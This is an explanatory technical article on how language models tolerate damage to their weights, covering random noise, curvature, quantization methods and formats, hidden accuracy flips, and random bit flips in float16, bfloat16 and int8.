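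The example is too extreme in attributing ten elevenths of the average rise in loss to one sharp direction. The noise along that direction can be close to zero in one draw and twice the usual size in the next, so repeated tests would give very different results. If 1,000 directions with a curvature of 10 shared the same total, the rise would typically vary by only about 4% between draws. Chen and colleagues saw nearly identical curves for different draws, which suggests that many directions contribute to the total, although benchmark scores can hide differences in loss.

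When Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried. They kept the change the same length as for random noise, so that only its direction differed. If that smallest step was 0.0005, as in their random-noise sweep, Qwen's coding ability survived random changes at least ten times as large. The true ratio could be far larger, since they tried no smaller steps. The experiment confirms that extremely harmful directions exist but doesn't measure how quickly abilities collapse along them.

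Directions produced by ordinary training fall between these extremes. Moving Qwen2.5-7B towards a version that Alibaba had trained further gave a basin much like the one for random noise. Moving it in the direction learned from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin. The harm also depends on which ability is measured. Chen and colleagues compared directions learned from insecure and secure code. The basin for general knowledge was equally wide in both directions, but the basin for safety was much narrower in the insecure direction.

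A model's tolerance of random damage doesn't show that it can tolerate damage someone has chosen, because the harm from random noise depends on the average curvature, whereas the harm from a chosen change can depend on the largest. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee against any change, but it applies to a model whose weights carry random noise, and it covers only very small distances. Suppose such a model scores 0.9 on average with noise of σ = 0.003. After any further change with a length of 0.003, its average score is still at least 0.61. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise itself has a length of about 251, more than 80,000 times the length of that change. Even the lightest fine-tuning they measured moved the weights by 0.07, more than 20 times that length.

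### How errors average inside a matrix product

Total curvature summarizes how sensitive a model is, and matrix multiplication partly explains why that sensitivity is so low. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum, often of thousands of terms. Suppose there are 4,096 terms of size 1, and noise gives each an independent error of about 0.1. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the error in the sum is typically about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. If all the errors had the same sign, it would be about 410.

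Whether 6.4 is a large error depends on the sum itself:

- If all the terms have the same sign, the sum is 4,096 and the error is about 0.16%.
- If the signs are random, the sum is typically only about 64 and the error is about 10%.

Adding many terms therefore doesn't always make noise harmless. When the signs are random, the terms cancel as much as their errors do, so the output's percentage error is as large as the weights'. Even partial agreement between the signs makes the error much smaller. If 60% of the terms are positive and 40% are negative, the sum is about 819 and the error is 0.8% of that.

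Training probably creates such agreement where it matters most. A row of weights gives a strong output when its pattern of positive and negative values matches the input's, because the products then mostly have the same sign. Strong outputs should therefore have small relative errors. An output close to zero can have a large relative error, but it usually contributes little to the next step.

The next matrix can also reduce errors when one of its rows matches the pattern of its inputs. Suppose the first matrix produces 4,096 outputs of equal size, each with an independent error of 10%. In the matching row, the correct terms all add up while the errors mostly cancel, so the relative error falls to 0.16% before the second matrix adds its own noise. Later layers can sometimes recover from larger errors too.

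This averaging works only if the errors are independent and the terms are similar in size. If every weight in a row is 10% too large, the output is also 10% too large. One dominant term also weakens the averaging. If one of the 4,096 terms is 1,000 and the rest are 1, all with the same sign, independent noise of 10% causes an error of about 2%, mostly from the large term, compared with 0.16% if all the terms were equal.

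### Flat minima

Training may itself favour weights that tolerate noise. A minimum is a point from which every small move raises the loss, and a flat minimum is one around which the loss rises slowly. Each training step estimates the slopes from a small random batch of text, so each update contains some random error. This error can move the weights to a much higher loss in a sharp minimum, but has little effect on the loss in a flat one. Over many steps, the weights should drift towards flatter regions.

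Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work on this tendency as a partial explanation for basins. As evidence, they show that the basin of their 127-million-parameter model widened gradually during training. The negative eigenvalues mean that a trained model is not exactly at a minimum, but the theoretical argument can still apply to the directions in which the loss curves upwards.

Redundancy is another source of flatness. Doubling every weight in an up-projection and halving every weight in the matching down-projection leaves the feed-forward block's output unchanged, provided neither projection has a bias (a constant added to its output). In many models, rotating the query and key matrices together also does not change how well any query matches any key. Chen and colleagues suggest that many such equivalent settings may lie close together and help form the basin, but they do not test this.

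Redundancy also makes flatness hard to measure. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that affect the loss only through their product, and its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same thing and both have zero loss. But the total curvature is 2a² + 2b², which is 4 for the first setting and about 200 for the second, so small absolute noise raises the loss about 50 times as much in the second. Small relative noise raises the loss equally in both, because each curvature is then multiplied by the square of its weight, and the sum is 4a²b², which is 4 for both settings.

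Chen and colleagues used noise of a fixed size, regardless of how large the weights were, so the widening basin is weaker evidence for flat minima than it seems. If the weights grew during training, the noise became smaller relative to them, which alone could have widened the basin.

### The local learning coefficient

Curvature also doesn't fully describe how the loss changes in redundant models. In the two-weight example, raising a by t and lowering b by t from a = b = 1 makes the product 1 − t² and the loss t⁴. The curvature in this direction is zero at the starting point, but the loss still rises, though much more slowly at first than it would in a direction with positive curvature.

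Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with redundant models, instead measures how much room there is around a solution. Consider all nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds that of the trained model by at most ε, and call the volume they fill V(ε). As ε approaches zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The constant c and the whole number m also depend on the solution, but λ has the greatest effect when ε is small. When λ is low, a large volume of nearby parameter settings stays within the permitted rise in loss, even if that rise is tiny.

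Urdshals and colleagues illustrate the law with models that have two weights. In an ordinary bowl-shaped valley, λ is 1, so dividing ε by 100 divides the volume by 100. If one of the weights has no effect on the loss, λ is ½ and the same change divides the volume by only 10. In a more redundant case, λ is ¼ and the volume is divided by roughly 3, ignoring the logarithm. For a bowl in d dimensions, λ is always d/2, and the steepness of the sides affects only the constant c.

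The theory suggests that models with a higher coefficient should tolerate less damage. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training. For each copy, they estimated the coefficient and found the critical noise level, the σ that raises the loss by a set amount (0.5 in the main comparison). With relative noise, the critical level mostly fell as the coefficient rose, as expected.

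They describe the results for absolute noise as "more complicated", probably because the size of the weights changed during training. As in the two-weight example, rescaling the weights changes a model's tolerance of absolute noise without changing what it computes.

Rounding gave the clearest result. The number of permitted values needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5 increased almost linearly with the coefficient. A straight line explained at least 98% of the variation within each model, although the fits left out some of the saved copies. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason why weights need so little precision. When Pythia models and their training data grow in proportion, the amount of information stored per weight appears to fall.

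These correlations are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. In most of the Pythia models, the estimated coefficient rises smoothly during training. Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting tolerance against the training step gives curves much like those from plotting it against the coefficient. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training could therefore show a similar relationship.

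The estimates are also doubtful. Nobody can compute a volume in billions of dimensions directly, so Urdshals and colleagues let the weights move at random near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss. They then multiply the average rise in loss by 30, their setting for the strength of that pull. An estimate of 100 would correspond to an average rise of 3.3, which multiplies perplexity by about 28. That is well outside the region of small ε that the theory describes. The coefficient and the critical noise level also both come from randomly disturbing the weights and measuring the loss, so we should expect some correlation between them.

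The estimated coefficients were in the hundreds, whereas the largest model would have a coefficient of more than 3 billion if its valley were bowl-shaped. Redundancy should lower the coefficient, but Urdshals and colleagues call their estimates unrealistic for large networks. They use the estimates to compare copies of the same model, which requires less accuracy.

### Where the small-noise formula fails

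The formula works only while the noise is small enough for curvature to predict the loss. The table compares its predictions with the measured loss of Chen and colleagues' 127-million-parameter model. The prediction is 800σ², with the coefficient chosen to match the measurement at σ = 0.010.

| Absolute noise, σ | Measured rise in loss | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
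| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.035 | 4.36 | 0.98 |

The measured rise is twice the prediction at 0.020 and more than four times it at 0.030. One reason is that errors in different layers multiply. If two matrices in a row each have a relative error of r, their combined output contains two errors of about size r and another of about r². The r² error is 1% with 10% noise and 25% with 50% noise. A transformer has dozens of layers, and strong noise in the early ones also gives the later ones inputs unlike any they received in training.

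The formula is even less useful for predicting when answers fail. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 0.74 to 0.11 as the noise rose from 0.004 to 0.0055. Over the same range, the square law predicts that the rise in loss would less than double. The total curvature doesn't measure how often the most probable token changes or how well the model copes with its own mistakes.

A single very large error doesn't average out, because the other errors are too small to cancel it. In the bfloat16 format, a weight of 0.02 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, which makes it about 7 × 10³⁶. If this happens in one of 4,096 equal terms, the other 4,095 no longer noticeably affect the sum. The change is also too large to predict its effect from the curvature at the original value. The harm depends on which weight changed, what input it multiplies and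 how later layers handle the result.

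## What does rounding weights to a few bits show about tolerance?

Nearly all leading models now have quantized versions, as Fang and colleagues point out, so there is far more evidence about rounding than about noise. Most models work almost as well with 8 bits per weight as with 16. At 4 bits their scores usually fall by a few per cent, and at 3 bits the loss depends heavily on the rounding method. At 2 bits, the standard methods can leave a model unable to solve even simple mathematics problems.

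Rounding a model's weights to a few bits amounts to a large natural experiment on their tolerance for error, though engineers choose the rounding to do as little harm as possible. Comparing it with random noise requires knowing how large the rounding error is.

### The size of the rounding error

Suppose the permitted values are evenly spaced, with a step of Δ between neighbours. No weight within the range is then more than Δ/2 from a permitted value. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two permitted values, its error e is equally likely to be anything from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, and the mean square error is

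(1/Δ) × ∫ e² de, taken from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, = Δ²/12

The typical (RMS) error is the square root of this, Δ/√12, or about 0.29 of a step.

Four bits give 16 values with 15 steps between them. If they cover the range from −0.06 to 0.06, each step is 0.12/15 = 0.008 and the typical rounding error is 0.008/√12, or about 0.0023. That is about 12% of a typical weight of 0.02.

When the range of weight values is fixed, removing a bit roughly doubles the rounding error. The error is 0.7% of a typical weight at 8 bits, 25% at 3 bits and 58% at 2 bits. If rounding were as harmful as random noise of the same size, the noise experiments would imply almost no loss at 8 bits, a moderate loss at 4, failure on harder tasks at 3 and complete failure at 2.

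### What one large weight does

The calculation assumed that every weight lies between −0.06 and 0.06. If a single outlier weight is 1, the range has to stretch from −1 to 1, and the 4-bit step grows to 2/15, or 0.133, more than twice the largest ordinary weight. The permitted values nearest to zero are then −0.067 and 0.067, so every ordinary weight is rounded to one of these and keeps only its sign. If zero were a permitted value, the ordinary weights would all become zero. Even 8-bit rounding would have a step of 0.0078, about as coarse as 4-bit rounding without the outlier.

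Real models do contain such outliers, in both their weights and their activations. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, measured how much harm a single outlier can do when activations are rounded. Rounding both the weights and the activations of OLMo-7B to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70. Keeping the single largest activation in each affected list of values at 16 bits lowered perplexity to 7.80, which removed about three quarters of the damage. In Mistral-7B, rounding raised perplexity only from 5.25 to 5.32, and the same correction made little difference.

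The simplest remedy is to divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that an outlier makes rounding coarser only for the weights in its block. Blocks of 64 or 128 weights are common. But the scales take up space. An 8-bit scale for every 32 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

Clipping the weights at a narrower limit makes the few largest ones less accurate but allows a smaller step for all the others. Clipping can help even without outliers. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, 2-bit rounding over the range ±0.06 has a typical error of 58% of the standard deviation. With the permitted values −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, the error falls to about 34%, although about 13% of the weights lie beyond ±0.03.

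Clipping does serious harm if the outlier is a super weight, which the model cannot do without. Yu and colleagues therefore clip all the outliers, round the weights and then restore the super weight at 16 bits. As they made the blocks larger, quality fell markedly with plain rounding but less with this correction, which affects only a handful of weights in the whole model.

Older methods protect many more weights. According to Yu and colleagues, Dettmers and others found in 2022 that language models above a certain size develop a few internal features with extremely large values, and that compressed models need these features to work well. Their method, LLM.int8(), uses 8 bits for most of the calculation and higher precision for those features. A later method, SqueezeLLM, keeps the top 0.05% of outlier weights at 16 bits, and Yu and colleagues found that these always included the super weights.

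AWQ, another widely used method, multiplies important groups of weights by a factor before rounding and compensates for it afterwards. If the rounding step stays the same, this divides the rounding error by that factor. For the super weight in Llama-7B, AWQ's automatic search produced a factor of 12.

Another method spreads an outlier over many values. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by the chipmaker Nvidia, does this with a Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts values in fixed patterns. If one of sixteen values is 1 and the rest are 0, the transform produces sixteen values of size 0.25, so the range is a quarter as wide. The transform is exactly reversible, so the only error comes from the rounding.

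### Accuracy at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Most recent results show very little loss at 8 bits. *Any-Rate* (2026) compared several methods on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and every method kept more than 99.5% of the 16-bit accuracy at both 6 and 8 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) also found that modern 8-bit methods maintain high accuracy, but that losses at 4 bits depended strongly on the method and task.

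Even rounding to 8 bits occasionally does serious damage. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. A related model fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. Lack of precision cannot explain why 8 bits did worse than 4. The 8-bit method may have handled outliers badly in these models, or the software may have had a fault.

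*QUASAR* (2026) gives a clearer comparison, because it applies several methods to the same model at 4, 3 and 2 bits. The model had been fine-tuned on mathematics, and the table shows its average score on five sets of problems. "Nearest value" is plain rounding, while GPTQ adjusts the weights not yet rounded to make up for earlier rounding errors. The error percentages come from the worked example above, and the real errors depend on details such as block size.

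| Bits per weight | Error in the worked example | Nearest value | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 46.1 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| 4 | 12% | 40.8 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.4 | 28.5 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Plain rounding seems to be about as harmful as random noise of the same size. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the score by 11%, and rounding to 3 bits lowered it by 90%. In the experiments with random noise, about 15% of a typical weight lowered scores on mathematics or coding by between a tenth and a third, and 25–30% lowered them by about half or more. The match is only rough because the models and tasks differ, but in both cases the limit for demanding tasks is around a quarter of a typical weight.

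Multiple-choice scores hold up much better at low precision. In *SignRoundV2* (2025), Qwen3-14B averaged 77.4% on six such tests at 16 bits and 71.1% at an average of 2.5 bits, with a method that gives some weights more bits than others. Guessing would score about 37.5%, so the model lost about 16% of its score above chance. At 2 bits, *Any-Rate*'s own method kept 69% of the original accuracy, while perplexity rose by a factor of 1.8.

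Small models can score close to chance when their weights are rounded to 2 bits. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested MobileLLM models on eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would average about 35%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 44.2% at 2 bits and 57.1% at 3 bits. A version with 125 million parameters, a twelfth as many, scored 47.5% at 4 bits, which is higher than the larger model's score at 2 bits.

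### Errors chosen to cancel

GPTQ does better at 3 bits because it chooses errors that offset one another. Suppose a matrix output is the sum of two weights times their inputs, both weights are 0.024, and the permitted values are 0.01 apart. If both inputs are always 1, the correct output is 0.048. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0.02 and gives 0.040, an error of 0.008.

A compensating method first rounds one weight to 0.02, which makes the output 0.004 too small. It then adds 0.004 to the other weight, bringing it to 0.028, and rounds that to 0.03. The output is 0.050, with an error of 0.002. The second weight ends up further from its original value than under plain rounding, but the output error is a quarter as large.

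This works only because the two inputs rise and fall together. If they were unrelated, the errors would usually not cancel, and the larger change in the second weight would do more harm. GPTQ therefore runs sample texts through the model to find which inputs tend to occur together. Random errors cancel only by chance, but GPTQ can offset an error in many ways because real matrices have thousands of inputs.

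Even plain rounding differs from Gaussian noise because its errors never exceed half a step, or 1.73 standard deviations, while about one Gaussian draw in twelve exceeds 1.73 standard deviations. This limit probably matters little for the average loss, since the rise in loss from small errors depends on their mean square, which a few larger errors among billions barely change. It matters more for individual weights that the model relies on.

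Rounding can also change large weights less than small ones. Many schemes scale each block of weights so that its largest weight falls on the largest permitted value, which leaves that weight with almost no rounding error. Random noise disturbs that weight as much as any other, or more if the noise is proportional to each weight's size.

### Models trained to work in four bits

Training can also adapt the weights to the rounding. In quantization-aware training, the developer keeps a precise copy of the weights but computes each prediction with a rounded version, then adjusts the precise copy to reduce the prediction's errors. Over many steps, this favours weights that still work after rounding. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) distinguishes this from native low-precision training, which also rounds the gradients (the slopes that determine each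 adjustment) to make training faster.

At 2 bits, the quantization method makes a large difference. In the *QUASAR* experiments, the model's average mathematics score was 0.6 with GPTQ, 18.7 with ordinary quantization-aware training, and 29.6 with *QUASAR*'s own version of that training. A model with 2-bit weights can therefore do a fair amount of mathematics, even though rounding an ordinary model to 2 bits leaves it able to do almost none, so the number of bits a model needs doesn't show how much rounding error it tolerates.

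Several developers now release models trained this way. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward block contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts hold over 90% of the weights. OpenAI ran the later stages of training with the expert weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 GiB, compared with about 218 GiB at 16 bits.

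MXFP4 stores each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, and multiplies it by a scale that 32 weights share. Including the 8-bit scale, this takes 4.25 bits per weight. The values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. The scale must be a power of two, which can leave the largest values unused. If the largest weight in a block is 0.05, a scale of 1/128 is slightly too small, because it reaches only 6/128, or 0.047. With the next scale, 1/64, the smallest step is 0.0078, and no weight in the block is large enough to be stored as 4 or 6.

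Nvidia's NVFP4 uses the same eight values, but with blocks of 16 weights and a more precise scale. In this example the scale could be about 0.0083, so the largest weight would be stored almost exactly and the smallest step would be about 0.0042. The extra precision requires another quarter of a bit per weight.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, says that ordinary quantization often substantially worsens models that reason at length before answering. It therefore used quantization-aware training for the experts of K2 Thinking, whose weights are stored as 4-bit whole numbers. The model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, describes the result as "lossless". But Moonshot ran all its published benchmarks on the 4-bit model, so they don't show what a 16-bit version would have scored.

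A model can be very capable with 4-bit weights. Kimi (2026) reports that K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit MXFP4 weights, scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scored 94.1% in the same comparison.

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports that converting one of Nvidia's models from 16 bits to a mix of formats, mostly NVFP4, reduced its size from 61.5 to 20.9 GB, with a median accuracy loss of less than 1% over 25 benchmarks. Because that figure is a median, up to 12 of the benchmarks could have had larger losses. Nvidia kept the more sensitive layers at 8 or 16 bits, which brought the average to 4.98 bits per weight.

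More such comparisons should be possible because some developers now publish both versions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists 16-bit and NVFP4 copies of the same trained models, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) offers 23 quantized builds of its six models alongside the original weights.

Native 4-bit training is less direct evidence about tolerance to damage. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of its matrix multiplications in 4 bits. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 62.62% for a model trained in 8 bits. On two coding tests, it averaged 56.67%, compared with 59.52% for the 8-bit model. But Nvidia kept the main copy of the weights at 32 bits during training and ran the tests at 16 bits. The scores therefore show that a model can learn despite rounding errors,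 but they don't show whether the finished model works with 4-bit weights.

The experiment also showed that some layers need more precision. Training failed when every linear layer (one that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights) used 4 bits, and the last few layers caused the failure. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia kept the final 15% of a later, larger model at higher precision. Its training loss was on average less than 0.4% above that of 16-bit comparison runs.

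Other 4-bit training runs had similar gaps in loss. The gap was 0.61% for a 16-billion-parameter model in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026). *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) started with a gap of about 0.4% and halved it by reducing oscillation, in which a weight keeps switching between two neighbouring permitted values. A small gap in loss may not matter in practice. In a test described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia switched to 8 bits late in training, and the loss improved but accuracy on the benchmarks did not.

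### Damage that averages hide

A model's score can stay almost the same while many of its answers change. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and rounding makes 40 of its right answers wrong and 35 of its wrong answers right. The score falls by half a point, from 70% to 69.5%, but 75 answers have changed between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* calls these changes flips and reports them in compressed models whose accuracy was close to the original's.

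When a test score improves after rounding, some wrong answers must have flipped to right. In *First-Order Error Matters* (2025), a rounded copy of Llama-3-8B had a 5% higher perplexity than the original but scored better on three tests and on average. Rounding removes information, so such gains are more likely to come from close decisions that happened to go the right way than from real improvement.

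An average over several tests can also hide a large loss on one of them. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that 4-bit and 8-bit rounding typically lowered accuracy by 1–4%. But the 8-bit copy of Microsoft's Phi-2 lost 17% on judging whether film reviews were positive or negative.

Rounding can also change how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) applied six rounding methods to Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tested whether the models were less certain when their answers were wrong. Accuracy rose with the total number of bits in the model, but uncertainty predicted errors best in medium-sized models at 4 bits. Rounding can therefore improve the relationship between confidence and accuracy, and measuring only accuracy would miss this.

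Rounding seems to harm long reasoning more than short answers, though this depends partly on how one measures the loss. In the *QUASAR* experiments, GPTQ at 3 bits lowered the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 83.8% to 71.0%, and its score on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder competition, from 22.9% to 11.2%. The losses in points are almost the same, at 12.8 and 11.7, but the model lost 15% of its MATH-500 score and about half of its AIME score.

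On GSM8K, which has easier problems with shorter solutions, the reported averages imply that accuracy fell only about 6 points, from 91.3% to about 85%. This fits the idea that errors accumulate over a long answer. At 2 bits, GPTQ raised the model's perplexity from 1.59 to 3.12, which means the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the right token fell from about 63% to 32%. GSM8K accuracy fell to 1.1%.

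Rounding may be especially likely to damage knowledge that the sample texts don't cover. *GSQ* (2026) took Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot had released in 4 bits, and reduced most of its expert weights to 2 bits. The model stayed close to its original score on the 2025 AIME problems and improved on MATH-500 and a coding test, but it did worse on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The texts used to choose the rounding were mostly about mathematics and code. With more varied texts and a newer model, K2.6, the loss on GPQA was much smaller. Because the model changed too, this is weak evidence that the narrow range of texts caused the original loss. The risk is still plausible, because a method that uses sample texts to decide which errors matter does nothing specific to protect abilities those texts never use.

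## What happens when stored bits flip at random?

The harm a flipped bit does depends mainly on which bit it is. A single flip can multiply a weight by more than 10³⁸, whereas rounding without clipping moves it by at most half a step. A floating-point model with 8 billion weights starts to fail when roughly one bit in 10 billion has flipped, because it then probably contains at least one enormous weight. Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers can't become enormous, and models usually still work when one in 3,300 of their bits has flipped.

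### One weight in three formats

Float16 stores a weight of 0.05 as roughly 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. The exponent bits hold the exponent plus 15, which here is 10, or 01010 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits adds 16 to the exponent and so multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, turning 0.05 into about 3,277. Flipping the last mantissa bit changes the weight by only about 0.06%.

In bfloat16, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.05 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 1.7 × 10³⁷. In int8, the same weight is stored as 50 if one step is worth 0.001. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 50 into −78 and the weight into −0.078. No single flip can change an int8 weight by more than 128 steps.

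| Bit flipped | float16 | bfloat16 | int8, step of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sign (top bit in int8) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.078 |
| Top exponent bit | 3,277 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | – |
| Next exponent bit | 0.0002 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | – |
| Last bit | 0.05002 | 0.0498 | 0.051 |

In both floating-point formats, the top exponent bit is 0 for every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude. Nearly all weights are that small, so flipping this bit almost always makes the weight much larger. For a weight of 0.05, the next exponent bit is 1, so flipping it shrinks the weight almost to zero. Among the remaining bits, the flip that causes the largest change raises the weight to 0.8.

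*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) works out how much sign and mantissa flips can change any bfloat16 weight. A sign flip changes the weight by exactly twice its size. Mantissa flips change it by less than its size, even if all seven bits flip. These errors are large for a single weight, but a few of them should hardly affect a model with billions of weights.

### How many flips to expect

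Each weight has one top exponent bit, so the expected number of flips in that position is the number of weights times the bit error rate. If flips are independent, the chance of no flips there is e raised to minus the expected number. The table gives the results for a float16 model with 8 billion weights.

| Bit error rate | Expected flips | In the top exponent bit | Chance of none there |
|---|---|---|---|
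| 10⁻¹² | 0.13 | 0.008 | 99% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1.3 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 128 | 8 | 0.03% |

This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a floating-point model should start to fail when the error rate approaches one divided by its number of weights. That is 10⁻⁹ for a model with a billion weights and 10⁻¹² for one with a trillion. The rule assumes that a single flip in the top exponent bit often does visible harm.

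### One flip at a time

Huang and colleagues ran their single-flip trials in float16 on 13 benchmarks. Averaged over the three models, flips in stored weights lowered multiple-choice scores by at most 1.9 points, while errors in activations lowered them by up to 4.25 points. The largest loss on generated answers was 5.01 points, on the coding test HumanEval, and came from flips in stored weights.

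These averages combine many harmless flips with a few very harmful ones. To separate them, Huang and colleagues flipped one bit position at a time in Phi's activations while the model processed the prompt. On BoolQ, flipping the top exponent bit lowered the score from 84.00% to 62.79%. They report scores of 80.46% to 92.89% for the other positions, but the highest looks like a misprint because it is almost nine points above the undamaged model's score.

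The top exponent bit seems to explain nearly all of the average harm on BoolQ. A random flip has a one-in-sixteen chance of hitting that bit, and a sixteenth of the 21.2-point loss from flipping it is 1.3 points. Flips at random positions in the same stage of the computation also lowered Phi's score by 1.3 points.

The HumanEval result doesn't fit this pattern. If only the top exponent bit mattered, the flip could cause at most one trial in sixteen to fail, so the score could drop by at most 2.7 points from its undamaged 42.4%, but it dropped by 5.0. Either smaller changes to a single weight can break a generated program, which would be surprising given how much noise models tolerate, or the flips didn't hit all bit positions equally often.

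Huang and colleagues also flipped two bits in the same weight. Phi's average over the 13 benchmarks fell from 65.54% undamaged (calculated from their results) to 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two. The second flip more than doubled the loss, from 1.6 to 3.6 points, though the researchers describe this as slightly lower resilience. The loss should roughly double, since two flips are almost twice as likely as one to hit the top exponent bit.

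They rank the formats, from most to least tolerant, as quantized integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. They attribute bfloat16's last place to its large exponent field, but float32 has just as many exponent bits. The likelier reason is that float32 has 32 bits and bfloat16 has 16, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit in float32. At the same bit error rate, a model would have as many of these flips in either format, and the difference should largely disappear.

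When a weight flip occurred while the model read the prompt, the 41.9-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Phi lost 0.7 points on ARC, a set of science questions, and the 3.8-billion-parameter version lost 1.4. Huang and colleagues explain that only 20–30% of the larger model's experts were active, so many flips hit weights that it didn't use. But the larger model has 11 times as many weights, so at the same bit error rate it would have 11 times as many flips, which would more than cancel its smaller loss per flip.

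### Where the error enters

Later layers can partly correct an error. When Huang and colleagues flipped activations in different blocks of Phi during the computation of the first answer token, the ARC score was between 81.26% and 82.21% for the first 29 blocks and between 80.16% and 80.39% for the last three. They conclude that transformers naturally correct errors, but that too few layers follow the last blocks to correct errors there.

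The correction is modest, though. The undamaged model scored 85.20%, so errors in the earlier blocks still lowered the score by 3.0 to 3.9 points, compared with about 5 for errors in the last three. The residual stream also limits correction, because layers only add to it. A moderate error becomes a smaller part of the stream as later blocks add their outputs, but an error of several thousand remains larger than everything else in the stream.

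Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, found the opposite pattern, with earlier layers more vulnerable. They flipped high bits in the integer results of int8 matrix multiplications in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model. The timing of the errors may explain the difference. In Huang and colleagues' test, the model had already processed the rest of the prompt correctly, so later blocks could still use intact keys and values for those tokens. Xie and colleagues introduced errors while the model was reading the prompt, so an error in an early block could affect the keys and values that every later block computed. Neither test shows which layers are most vulnerable to flips in stored weights.

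Both papers report that the down-projection is fragile. In the last block, errors in its output lowered BoolQ scores by 7 to 10 points in the three models Huang and colleagues tested, more than errors in any other part they compared. Their explanation is that reducing a vector to fewer numbers concentrates an error, while expanding it dilutes the error. That can't be the whole reason, because they flipped the bit after the down-projection had reduced the vector.

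Xie and colleagues give a better explanation, which also covers the attention output projection, the other fragile part in their tests. Both projections write directly to the residual stream, and the next step normalizes the whole vector. Suppose the stream has 3,072 entries of size 1 and an error adds 3,277 to one of them. The RMS of the vector rises from 1 to about 59, so normalization divides every correct entry by about 59, and the error dominates the next layer's input.

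An error elsewhere has more chances to shrink. A gate value near zero can almost remove an error in the up-projection. An error in the queries or keys can produce an enormous match score, but that score can only change the proportions in which attention mixes the values, and those proportions always add up to one.

Xie and colleagues also compared a few large errors with many small ones that had the same total. The two fragile parts tolerated the errors only when they were many and small. The other parts tolerated both extremes but failed with a moderate number of medium-sized errors. This helps explain why a model can keep working with noise in all of its weights but fail after one flip in the wrong place. Normalization can spread one large error to every entry of the vector, while small errors mostly average out.

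### From faulty reasoning to nonsense

At higher error rates, a model contains several harmful flips at once. Wen and colleagues found that the type of failure changed as the error rate rose from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. For mathematics, they tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems. At the lowest rates, most failed answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, some answers switched to another language or ended early. At high rates, the models mostly produced nonsense tokens.

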